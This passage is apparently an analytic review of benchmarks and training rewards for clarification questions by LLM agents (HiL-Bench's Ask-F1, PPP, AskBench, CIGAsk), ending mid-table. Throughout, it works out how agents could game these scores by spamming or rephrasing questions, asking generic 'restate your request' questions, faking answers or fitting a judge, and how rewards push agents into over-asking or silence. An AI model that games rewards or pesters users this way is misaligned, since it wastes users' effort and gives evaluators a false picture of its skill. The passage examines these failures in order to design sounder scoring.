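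The 97% figure also comes from questions asked by agents that had not been trained against this judge. Anyone can download the judge and train an agent against it, and that agent might find wordings that the judge accepts too easily.

### Whether Ask-F1 can be gamed

Trinh and colleagues claim that the structure of Ask-F1 "architecturally prevents gaming through question spam", but under the printed formula this holds only for questions that are irrelevant to every blocker. A question about a blocker the agent has already resolved still counts as relevant, so it raises precision and leaves recall unchanged.

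Suppose a task has four blockers, and an agent finds two of them by asking ten questions. Precision is 0.2, recall is 0.5 and the score is 0.29. The agent then asks one of its two good questions ten more times in different words, so 12 of its 20 questions are now relevant. Precision rises to 0.6 and the score to 0.55, although the agent has learned nothing new and the user has answered the same question eleven times. With enough repeats, the score would approach 0.67, the limit for an agent that finds half the blockers.

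The fix is to count each blocker only once when calculating precision. The table compares several ways of handling a task with four blockers. Undefined scores are entered as zero.

| What the agent does | Questions | Recall | Ask-F1 as printed | Ask-F1 with each blocker counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks one question it is sure of | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
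| Asks four questions and finds three blockers | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Works through a checklist of 40 and finds all four | 40 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Asks ten questions and finds two | 10 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Does the same, then rephrases a good question ten times | 20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

Scoring should penalize a repeated question only if the agent has already received an answer to it. Otherwise the judge's mistakes would hurt the agent twice, once when the judge rejects a good question and again when the agent rewords it.

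Trinh and colleagues knew of the problem, since their training reward penalizes a question that duplicates a resolved blocker. Their definition of the benchmark score has no such safeguard, though the program that calculates the score may. On the 150 database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per task, or 675 in all, and 54.3% of them were relevant, which is about 366. It resolved 61.2% of the 598 blockers, which is also 366. The two numbers agree, within rounding, for all four models in the main results and on both kinds of task, so hardly any question that counted as relevant was a repeat. Either the models almost never asked again once they had an answer, or the program leaves repeats out. Trinh and colleagues have released the code, and a developer should check how it treats repeats before training an agent on the score.

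Another low-effort strategy would still score well after the fix. An agent that asked exactly one question per task, always a good one, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of about 27%, since the tasks have 3.8 blockers on average. Its Ask-F1 would be 0.42, higher than six of the ten models in the paper's fuller set of results and level with Claude Opus 4.7. The agent would pass almost no tasks, because at least two blockers would always remain. Finding one good question takes some skill, but much less than finding all the blockers.

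A single score can also hide opposite faults. GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5.1 have similar Ask-F1 scores, at 28% and 30%, but GPT-5.3-Codex asked little (56% precision, 18% recall) while GLM-5.1 asked a great deal (23% precision, 42% recall). In their later work on complete coding agents, Trinh and colleagues consider precision and recall separately, treating recall as a measure of whether a user can trust the agent to raise a problem and precision as a measure of whether it can work without pestering people.

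### The list of blockers, and what happens after the answer

Ask-F1 works only if someone has listed every blocker beforehand. HiL-Bench's annotators could do this because they had created the gaps themselves. A real user's request comes with no such list, and even the benchmark's list may be incomplete. If an agent asks about a real ambiguity that the annotators overlooked, the judge marks the question irrelevant and precision falls. Some of the 46% of Claude's database questions that were marked irrelevant may have been reasonable.

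The formula is also undefined on a clear task, because there are no blockers and recall is zero divided by zero. Clear tasks can still count if the test builder pools the questions from all tasks before calculating precision, which appears to be how the published HiL-Bench figures were calculated. The agent in the previous section that asked four questions on every task, whether or not they were needed, would then have a precision of 50% on an even mix of clear and unclear tasks, and its Ask-F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67.

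But the pooled score depends on the mix of tasks. The agent that asked one question on every ClarifyCodeBench task, with a precision of 84%, would score 0.91 without ever deciding whether to ask. *VEHBench* (2026), a benchmark on designing devices that generate electricity from vibration, has a rule that avoids this. For each task the model must propose a design, declare the task infeasible or request missing information. Its score for requests is

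share of tasks with missing information on which it asks × (1 − share of the other tasks on which it asks).

An agent that always asks gets 1 × 0 and an agent that never asks gets 0 × 1, so both score zero whatever the mix of tasks. The simplest remaining strategy is to toss a coin, which earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Subtracting the second share from the first would reduce the coin-tosser's score to zero as well. The product measures only the decision to ask, so the content of the question needs a separate score.

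None of these formulas measures what the agent does with the answer. An agent could ask about all four blockers, ignore the replies and still get a perfect Ask-F1. Trinh and colleagues argue that asking and success are tightly linked because no task can be passed with a blocker unresolved, but resolving the blockers isn't enough to pass. On the coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an Ask-F1 of 41% and passed 5%, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 31% and passed 15%.

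In a similar case on the leaderboard page by Trinh and colleagues, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both passed about 20% of all tasks, although Gemini's Ask-F1 was 13 points higher. The page attributes this to GLM asking fewer questions but making better use of the answers. GLM may have used the answers better, but it can't have asked fewer questions, since its precision and recall imply nearly seven per task, compared with between four and five for Gemini. A developer needs the pass rate next to Ask-F1, because only the pass rate can show that an agent ignores answers.

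### Putting a price on wrong answers

A different approach is to leave the questions alone and charge for acting wrongly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this for ordinary question-answering tests, where a model can answer or say "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers simply as right or wrong and give nothing for admitting uncertainty. The best strategy on such a test is always to guess. Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, discouraged guessing by taking off points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues suggest doing the same with a stated threshold t:

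- A right answer earns 1.
- Deferring earns 0.
- A wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t).

If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model whose confidence matches its chance of being right should answer when that confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise defer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At a confidence of 0.6, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should defer. At a confidence of 0.9, answering scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 on average, so it should answer. The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which must be an error. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds, and a model with 70% confidence would then gain by guessing.

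For an agent, p has to be the chance that the whole result is right. If four details are missing and the agent is 90% sure of each guess, each guess on its own is above the 0.75 threshold. But if the guesses are independent, the chance that all four are right is only 66%, so the agent should defer.

Under this rule, an agent gains nothing by spamming questions or by staying silent when it is unsure. The easiest strategy is to defer on everything, which scores zero. That is poor, but it is better than the average score of an agent that always acts and is right 70% of the time, which is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Whether this ranking is fair depends on whether a mistake does three times as much harm as a success does good.

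Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, t, so that a tester can check the model's judgement. The tester runs the same questions at several thresholds and sees whether the model becomes more cautious as the penalty rises. An agent that defers out of habit would defer equally often at every threshold. In the *Nature* version of their paper, they call such a test an open rubric. Passing it doesn't guarantee good judgement in ordinary use, though, because a user who asks for a change to a database won't mention how much harm a mistake would do.

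The rule needs a change before it can score questions to a user. In a question-answering test, "I don't know" ends the matter, so zero is a sensible reward. An agent that asks a question usually gets an answer and can then finish the task. If it earned the full point for that, it would do best to ask every time. Suppose instead that a question costs c, so that asking and then succeeding earns 1 − c, and that a wrong result costs L. Acting at once is better only if

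chance of error < c / (1 + L).

With L = 3 and c = 1, the agent should act if its chance of error is below 25%, which is the original rule at t = 0.75. The original rule therefore amounts to deducting a full point for each question, the same number of points the agent gets for finishing the task. For the user in the first section, who would rather answer a question than accept an 8% risk of error, c should be about a third of a point. The agent with a confidence of 0.9 should then ask, since asking scores 0.67 and acting scores 0.6 on average.

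Penalizing errors fails in several situations, most of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. One penalty covers all mistakes, so an agent loses as many points for naming a file badly as for deleting a database. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, which varies with the task and the user, and prefer an explicit threshold, even an arbitrary one. For an agent with access to live systems, a test builder would probably have to set at least a few penalty levels.

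The rule also assumes that the grader can recognize a wrong answer from the request and the reply. In the paper's example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Nothing in the exchange shows that the answer is wrong. Clarification questions are meant for cases like this, and to score them the test builder still has to record the user's intention in advance, as HiL-Bench does.

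Under the original rule, a precise question and a bare "I'm not sure" both score zero. With a penalty for each question, their scores differ only if the simulated user withholds the answer from an agent that asks badly.

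## Rewarding and penalizing each question during training

A score such as Ask-F1 makes a poor training reward because it gives one number for a whole attempt. If an agent asks eight questions and only two are useful, training strengthens or weakens all eight together. A weak model may also find no blockers in any of its attempts at a task, so they all score zero and the algorithm has no differences to learn from. Developers therefore split the score into small rewards and penalties for individual questions, a technique called reward shaping. The agent then learns to maximize their sum, which can favour behaviour that would lower the original score.

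### HiL-Bench's reward

Trinh and colleagues trained a model on HiL-Bench with a shaped version of Ask-F1. A question that targets a blocker adds 0.3 to the reward. A question that is irrelevant, or that concerns a blocker the agent has already resolved, subtracts 0.1. At the end, the agent also receives a reward equal to its recall, which they call coverage. The table compares the total rewards with Ask-F1 for a task with four blockers.

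| What the agent does | Reward for questions | Coverage | Total reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks two good questions and stops | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| Asks four good questions | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| Asks four good questions and ten useless ones | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| Asks four good questions and 21 useless ones | −0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

The agent that asks 14 questions earns slightly more than the one that asks two good questions and stops, although its Ask-F1 is much lower. If both attempts occurred in training, the algorithm would push the model towards asking 14 questions. That is defensible on HiL-Bench, where only an agent with all four answers can pass, but the user would have to deal with ten pointless questions.

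The reward also determines how promising a question must be before it is worth asking. If p is the chance that a question finds a new blocker, the expected reward for the question alone is

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1,

which is positive when p is above 25%. But finding one of four blockers also adds 0.25 to the coverage. The expected gain is then

0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.65p − 0.1,

and the break-even chance falls to about 15%. With three blockers it is 14%, and with five it is 17%. An agent that asks every question above this threshold could end up asking five useless questions for each useful one.

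Under Ask-F1, the break-even chance of a question finding a blocker rises with the agent's score. An agent that has found three of four blockers with three questions has a score of 0.86 and should ask again only if the chance of finding the last blocker is above half that score, or 43%. Under the shaped reward, the break-even chance stays at 15%. A question with a 30% chance of finding the last blocker would therefore raise the expected reward but lower the expected Ask-F1.

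Trinh and colleagues made the reward larger than the penalty to encourage the model to try asking questions. If both were 0.3, the break-even chance would be 35% even with coverage included, and a weak model whose questions rarely find a blocker would learn to stop asking. They also set the coverage reward to zero when the agent finds no blockers. They say this prevents the model from avoiding questions altogether, but coverage is already zero in that case, so the rule changes nothing. The model's only incentive to ask is that a reasonably good question earns more than the 0 it gets for asking nothing.

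The published reward gives no credit for passing the task, so an agent could collect all four answers, submit no work and still earn the maximum of 2.2.

### What the training run achieved

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and tested on 30 further tasks of each kind.

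Trinh and colleagues report that Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% on database tasks and from 4% to 21% on coding tasks. Precision and recall both improved, so the model did not simply ask more. The share of tasks passed in at least one of three attempts rose from 11% to 24% on database tasks and from 1% to 7% on coding tasks. There were only 30 tasks of each kind, so these gains amount to about four database tasks and two coding tasks, and their size is very uncertain. The reward gave no credit for passing, so any real gain probably came from the answers the model had learned to obtain.

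The training also transferred between kinds of task. The version trained on coding tasks reached an Ask-F1 of about 30% on database tasks, and the version trained on database tasks reached about 12% on coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone, rather than rules specific to one kind of task.

The experiment can't establish this, because every task in HiL-Bench has information missing. A model could have learned that a few things are always missing and that it should look for them. That lesson would carry over from database tasks to coding tasks, where it is also true. If the model had some skill at finding gaps, it would improve in both recall and precision.

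Adding clear tasks to the training set would help, since every question on them would incur the 0.1 penalty, but it might not stop needless questions. Suppose half the tasks are clear, the agent can't tell which, and its first question finds a blocker on 40% of the tasks that have blockers. The question then succeeds on 20% of all tasks, above the 15% needed to break even. The agent would maximize its reward by asking on every task, and its false-ask rate would be 100%. The developer would need a larger penalty or a model that can tell the two kinds of task apart.

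### PPP: penalties based on the user's effort

HiL-Bench's reward needs a list of blockers for each task. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, instead penalize questions according to how much work they give the user. Their training method is called PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalization, and it runs in an environment called UserVille. There, a language model turns a precise request into a vague one, shortening the average software issue from 194 words to 11. The agent can then put questions to a simulated user, who has the precise version. The simulated user sorts each question into one of three classes:

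- Low effort: the precise request contains the answer.
- Medium effort: the precise request doesn't contain the answer, and the user thinks about it before replying "I don't know".
- High effort: the user would have to do further work, such as reading documentation or exploring the code.

The agent earns a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are low effort. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. These amounts are added to a task score of at most 1, so a single high-effort question can cancel half of a perfect score. Other terms in the reward depend on whether the agent follows the user's preferences about questions. Sun and colleagues defined 20 such preferences and used 12 in training. For example, one user wants no questions, another answers only multiple-choice questions, and a third wants at least three questions, whether or not the task requires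 them.

The bonus is the same for one easy question as for ten, so the agent can't increase it by asking more of them. Most of the incentive to ask comes from the task score, which rises if the answers help. This incentive is closer to the value of information than a fixed reward for each relevant question would be.

However, the training formula has a weakness because it limits each attempt's total to between 0 and 1. An attempt that fails completely can't go below 0, so it is penalized no more for twenty medium-effort questions than for one. A perfect attempt gains nothing from the bonus because its total is already 1. The bonus matters most when every attempt at a task fails. If attempts without questions don't receive it, a failed attempt that asks one easy question scores higher than those that ask none, and the algorithm magnifies the difference, as in the first section's example. The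 agent could learn to ask an easy question on tasks it can't solve, even if the answer doesn't help it.

### What the penalties and the bonus changed

In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues compared the numbers of questions with and without these terms. The last column follows from the other two.

| Reward | Questions | Good questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 2.26 |
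| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The share of good questions rose from 51% to 90% with the penalties, and to 93% when the bonus was added. But the penalties removed 70% of the good questions and nearly all the others. The bonus brought back some of the good questions but not the others, which suggests that even a small reward can counteract excessive caution. The final agent still asked fewer than half as many good questions as the agent with no penalties. Some of the good questions it stopped asking may have been unnecessary, but without task results in this comparison, we can't tell whether it lost information it needed.

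The main experiment does include task results. Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, to find which functions in a program a fix would have to change. The table gives the results on vague requests. The task score measures how well the agent's list of functions matches the correct one. The preference score covers only the sessions in which the agent asked a question.

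| Training reward | Task score | Low-effort sessions (%) | Preferences followed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Rewarding the task alone produced as good a task score as using all three rewards. The two extra rewards improved the behaviors they directly rewarded, as measured by the same kind of simulated user that had assigned the rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that agents with no incentive to limit the user's effort ask many poor questions and do worse at the task. The result for the agent trained on task and preferences is consistent with this, but the agent trained on the task alone also lacked that incentive and had the highest task score.

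With the full reward, the agent's average number of questions per session rose from 0.5 to 1.2 during training, mainly because it asked more low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions became more common and then declined, while high-effort ones stayed rare. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the agent first learned to ask more questions and then learned to ask better ones. Without the effort terms in the reward, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

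Unlike HiL-Bench, PPP was also tested on clear requests. After training, the agent asked questions in 100% of sessions with vague software requests, up from 50%, but still asked in few sessions with precise ones. This is better evidence of judgement than a high score on vague requests alone. But the vague requests were far shorter than the precise ones, so the agent could have told them apart by length. A harder test would use long requests with one important detail missing.

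### How people responded to the trained agent

Sun and colleagues also had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents in 300 sessions, with 100 software tasks per agent. The participants gave the PPP agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, while the other two did so in 35%. Participants found the number of questions about right in 79% of the PPP sessions.

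The trained agent resolved 71% of the tasks and the untrained one 70%, so participants probably rated the trained agent higher because of how it interacted with them, not because of what it achieved. They may simply have liked being consulted. They could also see the full problem description and a correct fix, which made the agent's questions easier to answer than they would be for someone who had only noticed a bug.

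The agent also asked people more high-effort questions than the other two agents did, although such questions had been rare in training. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to a difference between simulated and real effort. Some participants complained that the agent asked too many questions, asked generic ones or repeated itself. When they couldn't supply a detail, the conversation sometimes repeated without making progress.

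### Whether "restate your full request" counts as low effort

Under PPP's definitions, an agent could qualify for the bonus by asking the user to restate the full request. The question counts as low effort because the precise request contains the whole answer. It would also satisfy a simulated user who wants short questions. If the simulated user complied, the agent would get everything missing from the vague request without working out what was missing. A real person typing 40 words a minute would need almost five minutes to write out 194 words.

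Some of the preferences would discourage this. One user answers only multiple-choice questions, and another wants the agent to ask only after it has tried the task and met a real obstacle. The simulated user might also give a short summary instead of the full text. But Sun and colleagues don't report a test for broad requests, and the agent's average of about one question per session could reflect either broad or precise questions. In their published example, the agent asks a precise question about which sequence of operations caused a particular error message. The complaints about generic questions suggest that some of its other questions were less precise.

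Other designs try to stop models from earning reward with generic questions. HiL-Bench's judge rejects broad questions. *Asking What Matters* also rewards questions whose answers appear in the full request, but it penalizes generic ones so that the model can't learn one wording that works for every request. *InfoPO* (2026), which rewards questions for the information they bring, calls this problem "open-question reward hacking" and checks for it by comparing specific questions with ones like "Could you tell me more?"

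### When answering early costs more than a pointless question

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) penalizes the model for answering too soon. Its benchmark, AskBench, either removes details from ordinary exam questions, so that a 65-year-old man with diabetes and sudden chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain, or adds false claims that the model has to correct. Each question comes with a rubric listing the missing details or false claims. The model usually has three turns and must answer on the last.

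A judge model assigns the rewards. On the earlier turns they are:

- −2.0 for giving a final answer.
- −0.8 for a question that targets nothing on the checklist.
- +0.8 for a question that targets some of the items.
- +1.0 for a question that targets all of them.

On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs 1, and another question costs 2.

A pointless question on an early turn therefore earns 1.2 points more than an answer. The printed formula makes no exception for an agent that already has all the information, and it doesn't check whether an item has come up before. If an agent's first question covers the whole checklist and the user answers it, the agent can ask the same question again, then answer correctly, and earn 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points in total. If it answers correctly on the second turn instead, it earns at most 2, and only −1 if the penalty for an early answer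 applies. The training program may handle these cases better than the formula, but the results show the kind of over-asking that the formula encourages.

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The version trained on questions with missing details raised its accuracy on such questions from 33% to 62%. It resolved the whole checklist before answering in 68% of cases, up from 21%, and asked a redundant question in only 3%. On questions with false claims, the version trained to correct them resolved the whole checklist in 89% of cases, up from 19%, but it asked redundant questions after everything was resolved in 46%, up from less than 1%. Its accuracy on these questions was 55%, while the version trained on missing details reached 63% and asked redundant questions less than half as often.

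Both versions also became more likely to question users who had given a clear task. On IN3, a set of clear and vague tasks, the original model never asked a question when the task was clear. After training, one version asked on 37.5% of clear tasks and the other on 50%. All the published rates on clear tasks are multiples of one-eighth, so there were probably only eight such tasks, and the increases would amount to three and four tasks. Still, it isn't surprising that the rates rose, because every training conversation began with an altered question and answering directly was never the right first move. Zhao and colleagues treat needless questions as a secondary matter of efficiency that developers can adjust.

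Rewards for individual questions also depend on less reliable judgements than rewards for final answers do. When Zhao and colleagues had three models judge the same 50 conversations, each pair of models agreed in 96% to 98% of cases on whether the final answer was correct, but in only 60% to 80% on which checklist items the earlier questions had covered. A model trained on judgements of individual questions may learn the habits of one particular judge.

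The results on ordinary examination questions raise a similar concern. The version trained on false claims scored 99.2% on MedQA, a set of medical questions, up from 65.3% before training and above the 94.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. It seems unlikely that a small model gained so much medical knowledge from this training. The same judge supplied the training rewards and graded the test answers, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge. Overlap between the training and test questions could also explain the gain. For the version trained on questions with missing details, a different judge confirmed the gains on that kind of question, but Zhao and colleagues report no such check for the version trained on false claims.

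### Rewards that lead to silence or have no effect

Training can also push a model towards doing nothing. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) describes this in agents that search for information and then answer a question. A missing answer earned zero, the same as a wrong one. During training, the share of questions the agent answered fell sharply, while its accuracy on the ones it answered stayed about the same. Adding small penalties for not searching or not answering solved the problem.

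Rewards for asking can also teach an agent to stay silent, since failed questions are usually penalized and silence often isn't. None of the question rewards described above produced complete silence, though PPP with penalties alone reduced the average to less than one question per session. To prevent silence, HiL-Bench uses a low penalty for failed questions, and AskBench uses a high penalty for answering early. The AskBench penalty is also a likely cause of the redundant questions in its results.

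A reward may also fail to change behaviour. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which studies users who leave details out of their replies, added a bonus of 0.1 to the task reward of a 4-billion-parameter model that had already learned the task. One version rewarded any attempt to repair the gap, such as asking for the missing information, and another rewarded only attempts that recovered it. After 40 more steps of training, the model attempted repairs no more often than a control trained on the task reward alone, and it was no more successful. The bonus was probably too small compared with the difference between success and failure. If half the attempts at a task succeed and earn 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a bonus of 0.1 shifts the advantage by only about 0.2. The size of a bonus is hard to choose because the same 0.1 could be decisive on a task where all attempts otherwise score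 the same.

A reward that ignores the content of questions can change them in unwanted ways. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) trained agents on pairs of choices in which asking was better than stopping too early, whatever the question was. Average question length rose by between 11% and 74% in the versions it reports, and all of them exceeded its length limit. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) addresses such side effects with separate penalties for repeating a question, asking several at once and failing to stop.

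### Telling the agent what a question costs

All these rewards fix the price of a question in advance, so the agent learns one level of willingness to ask for every user. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, instead put the price in the prompt and vary it during training. The assistant can answer directly, give answers for several possible meanings, or ask a question. Its reward is

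accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer,

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and the prompt states α and β. A question is worth asking if it raises the expected accuracy by more than α points.

Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, with another copy of it playing the user. They sampled many conversations for each query under various penalties. They then found which course of action had the highest average reward across everything the user might have meant, and trained the model on the best conversations that followed it. Without the averaging, a lucky guess would look like a good decision.

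The trained model asked less often as the stated penalty for asking rose. The table shows how often it asked on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, many of them ambiguous. One example is how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The two Gemini models were told the penalties in their prompts but received no special training.

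| Model | Asks when α = 0 | Asks when α = 2 | Asks when α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for each one rose. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked fewer as it rose, so current models may respond sensibly to a stated penalty without special training. The trained model also adjusted smoothly to penalties it had not seen in training, which an agent that asked purely out of habit would not have done.

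It is easier for a model to learn how often to ask than when to ask. When Berant and colleagues raised the penalty for asking from 0 to 20, the trained model asked less, but it was often wrong about which questions to give up. Where the best decision about asking changed, the model made the correct change for 45% of AmbigQA queries and 62% of those in PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents. When the model changed its decision, it was right about half the time on AmbigQA and 58% of the time on PACIFIC.

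The model also asked on 26% of the unambiguous queries in AmbigQA and 21% of those in PACIFIC, compared with 40% and 43% of the ambiguous ones. Some of this follows from the reward, since a third of the penalties used in training were zero, and a needless question then doesn't lower the reward. Even a policy chosen with hindsight to maximize the reward asked on 20% and 16% of the unambiguous queries. But a penalty of zero is unrealistic, and needless questions can lower accuracy as well as waste time. When Berant and colleagues made the untrained model ask on every PACIFIC query, its accuracy rose from 52 to 63 on the ambiguous queries but fell from 72 to 69 on the unambiguous ones.

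The experiment allowed only one question per conversation, so it didn't test whether a stated penalty would prevent long checklists or repeated questions. The method also requires someone to set the penalty. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring it from a user's preferences or feedback, but leave that to future work.

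## Rewarding the information a question brings

The methods in the previous section reward a question for its topic or penalize it for the effort it demands of the user. Another approach rewards a question only if the user's reply makes the right result more likely or changes what the agent does next. Perfunctory questions therefore earn nothing, however relevant they sound.

A bonus for asking is much less precise than a bonus for the information a question brings. When *Not Every User Says It All* added a bonus for any attempt to recover missing information, 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions after the user's opening message.

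Li, Wu and Meng give an example of the difference. A user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, the user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. A trained model asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and gives the right figure. Both models ask about the right topic, but only the trained model's question gets a useful reply.

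### How CIGAsk scores a question

Li, Wu and Meng call their training method CIGAsk. After each question, a frozen copy of the model, which training doesn't change, reads the conversation twice, once with the user's reply and once without it. Each time, it calculates the probability of the right answer, which the training data supplies. The information gain is

IG = log P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(right answer | conversation without the reply).

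Suppose the frozen model gives the right figure a 40% chance without the reply and a 90% chance with it. The gain is log(0.9/0.4) = 0.81. If the user only repeats the request, the chance stays at 40% and the gain is zero. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and multiplies it by 0.3, so a question can earn at most 0.6 and lose at most 0.15.

Both versions of the conversation include the question, so an agent can't earn the reward by writing a question that hints at the answer, because the hint would raise both probabilities.

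The information reward comes on top of a reward of up to 1 for the final answer, which depends on how many words it shares with the right one. A third term depends on whether the dataset labels the query as ambiguous:

- Asking on an ambiguous query earns 0.3.
- Not asking on an ambiguous query costs 0.3.
- Asking on a clear query costs 0.3.
- Not asking on a clear query earns nothing.

This bonus is necessary because the information reward can teach the model which questions are better but gives it little reason to start asking. The model attempts each query five times, and the algorithm compares each question's information reward only with those of other questions about the same query. If only one attempt contains a question, there is nothing to compare it with, so the information reward has no effect.

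### What each part of the reward contributed

Li, Wu and Meng trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the simulated user. The main test was PACIFIC, the set of questions about financial documents. Before training, when the 7B model was free to choose whether to ask, it asked on 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of the clear ones, so it was not asking more often where a question was needed.

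The table shows the 7B model's results with different parts of the reward removed. Accuracy is the word-overlap score, and recall is the share of ambiguous queries for which the model asked a question.

| Reward | Accuracy | Accuracy after asking | Recall | False-ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.873 | 0.260 |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 0.171 | 0.036 |
| Without the information reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.763 | 0.167 |
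| With neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 0.087 | 0.035 |
| Full reward, but the model in training scores itself | 0.607 | 0.359 | 0.233 | 0.098 |

Removing the bonus made the model nearly stop asking, even though it could still earn the information reward. Removing the information reward had a smaller effect on how often the model asked, and lowered its accuracy after asking from 0.768 to 0.700.

The information reward seemed to matter much more for the 3B model. Without it, the model learned to ask about as often, but its accuracy after asking fell to near zero, compared with 0.633 with the full reward. Li, Wu and Meng conclude that small models benefit more from rewards for individual questions. But the same model had scored 0.543 without asking anything before reinforcement learning, so useless questions alone would not explain the drop. The model may have lost the ability to return to the task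 after an exchange with the user. One pair of training runs is too few to tell whether the information reward would reliably prevent that.

Li, Wu and Meng also found two common kinds of fake question. In one, the model wrote a question and then a plausible answer to it, without waiting for the user. In the other, it restated the query without asking anything. The user has nothing to answer in either case, so these questions don't bring much information. Without the bonus, the share of questions that failed in such ways roughly doubled, and the model asked so rarely that the information reward probably had few questions to compare.

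All these results come from single training runs, so chance could account for some of the differences. Accuracy fell from 0.795 to 0.703 when Li, Wu and Meng raised the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5, and to 0.702 when they lowered it to 0.1. Both drops are larger than the one from removing the information reward altogether. The effect of the bonus on recall is much too large to attribute to chance.

### Whether the scoring model has to be frozen

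When the model in training calculated its own information gain, recall fell to 0.233 and accuracy after asking fell to 0.359 (last row of the table). Li, Wu and Meng attribute this to the score shifting as the model changes, so that the same question can earn different rewards at different times. Such a model could also raise its score by becoming worse at answering without the reply, which would widen the gap between the two probabilities.

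Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) didn't run into this problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent, and had the same model score the questions. The reward was how much the customer's reply raised the average log-probability of a text describing the customer's true goal. During training, the probability without the reply stayed about level while the probability with it rose, so the gain seems to have come from the replies. A frozen scorer is safer, but one failed run isn't enough evidence that it is essential.

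Using the difference between two probabilities as the reward seems to matter. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the probability after the reply, the agent completed 12.8% of its tasks, fewer than the 15.4% it completed without asking questions. With the difference as the reward, it completed 17.8%. In a related experiment on following instructions, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) rewarded answers for their probability under a reference model. The answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average and became repetitive, while their rated quality fell by about half. CIGAsk is less exposed to this problem because the model doesn't write the text whose probability determines its reward.

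Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. The agent trained this way asked 2.9 questions per task and completed 13.2% of the tasks, while the agent trained on information gain asked 1.3 questions per task. The differences in task completion are small and uncertain, since even an agent given the customer's full request at the start completed only 18%. The difference in the number of questions is more informative, because the untrained model asked 4.2 per task.

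### Why most of CIGAsk's questions were still needless

The model would ask about more clear queries than ambiguous ones, even though its recall of 0.873 and false-ask rate of 0.260 make it seem fairly selective. This is because only 16% of the PACIFIC queries are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, 160 would need a question and 840 would not. The model would ask on 140 of the ambiguous queries (0.873 × 160) and 218 of the clear ones (0.260 × 840). If it asked one question each time, 61% of its questions would be needless.

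The table gives the same calculation for other versions, including two that Li, Wu and Meng trained from different models with the full reward.

| Version | Needed questions | Needless questions | Ambiguous queries missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, full reward | 140 | 218 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without the information reward | 122 | 140 | 38 |
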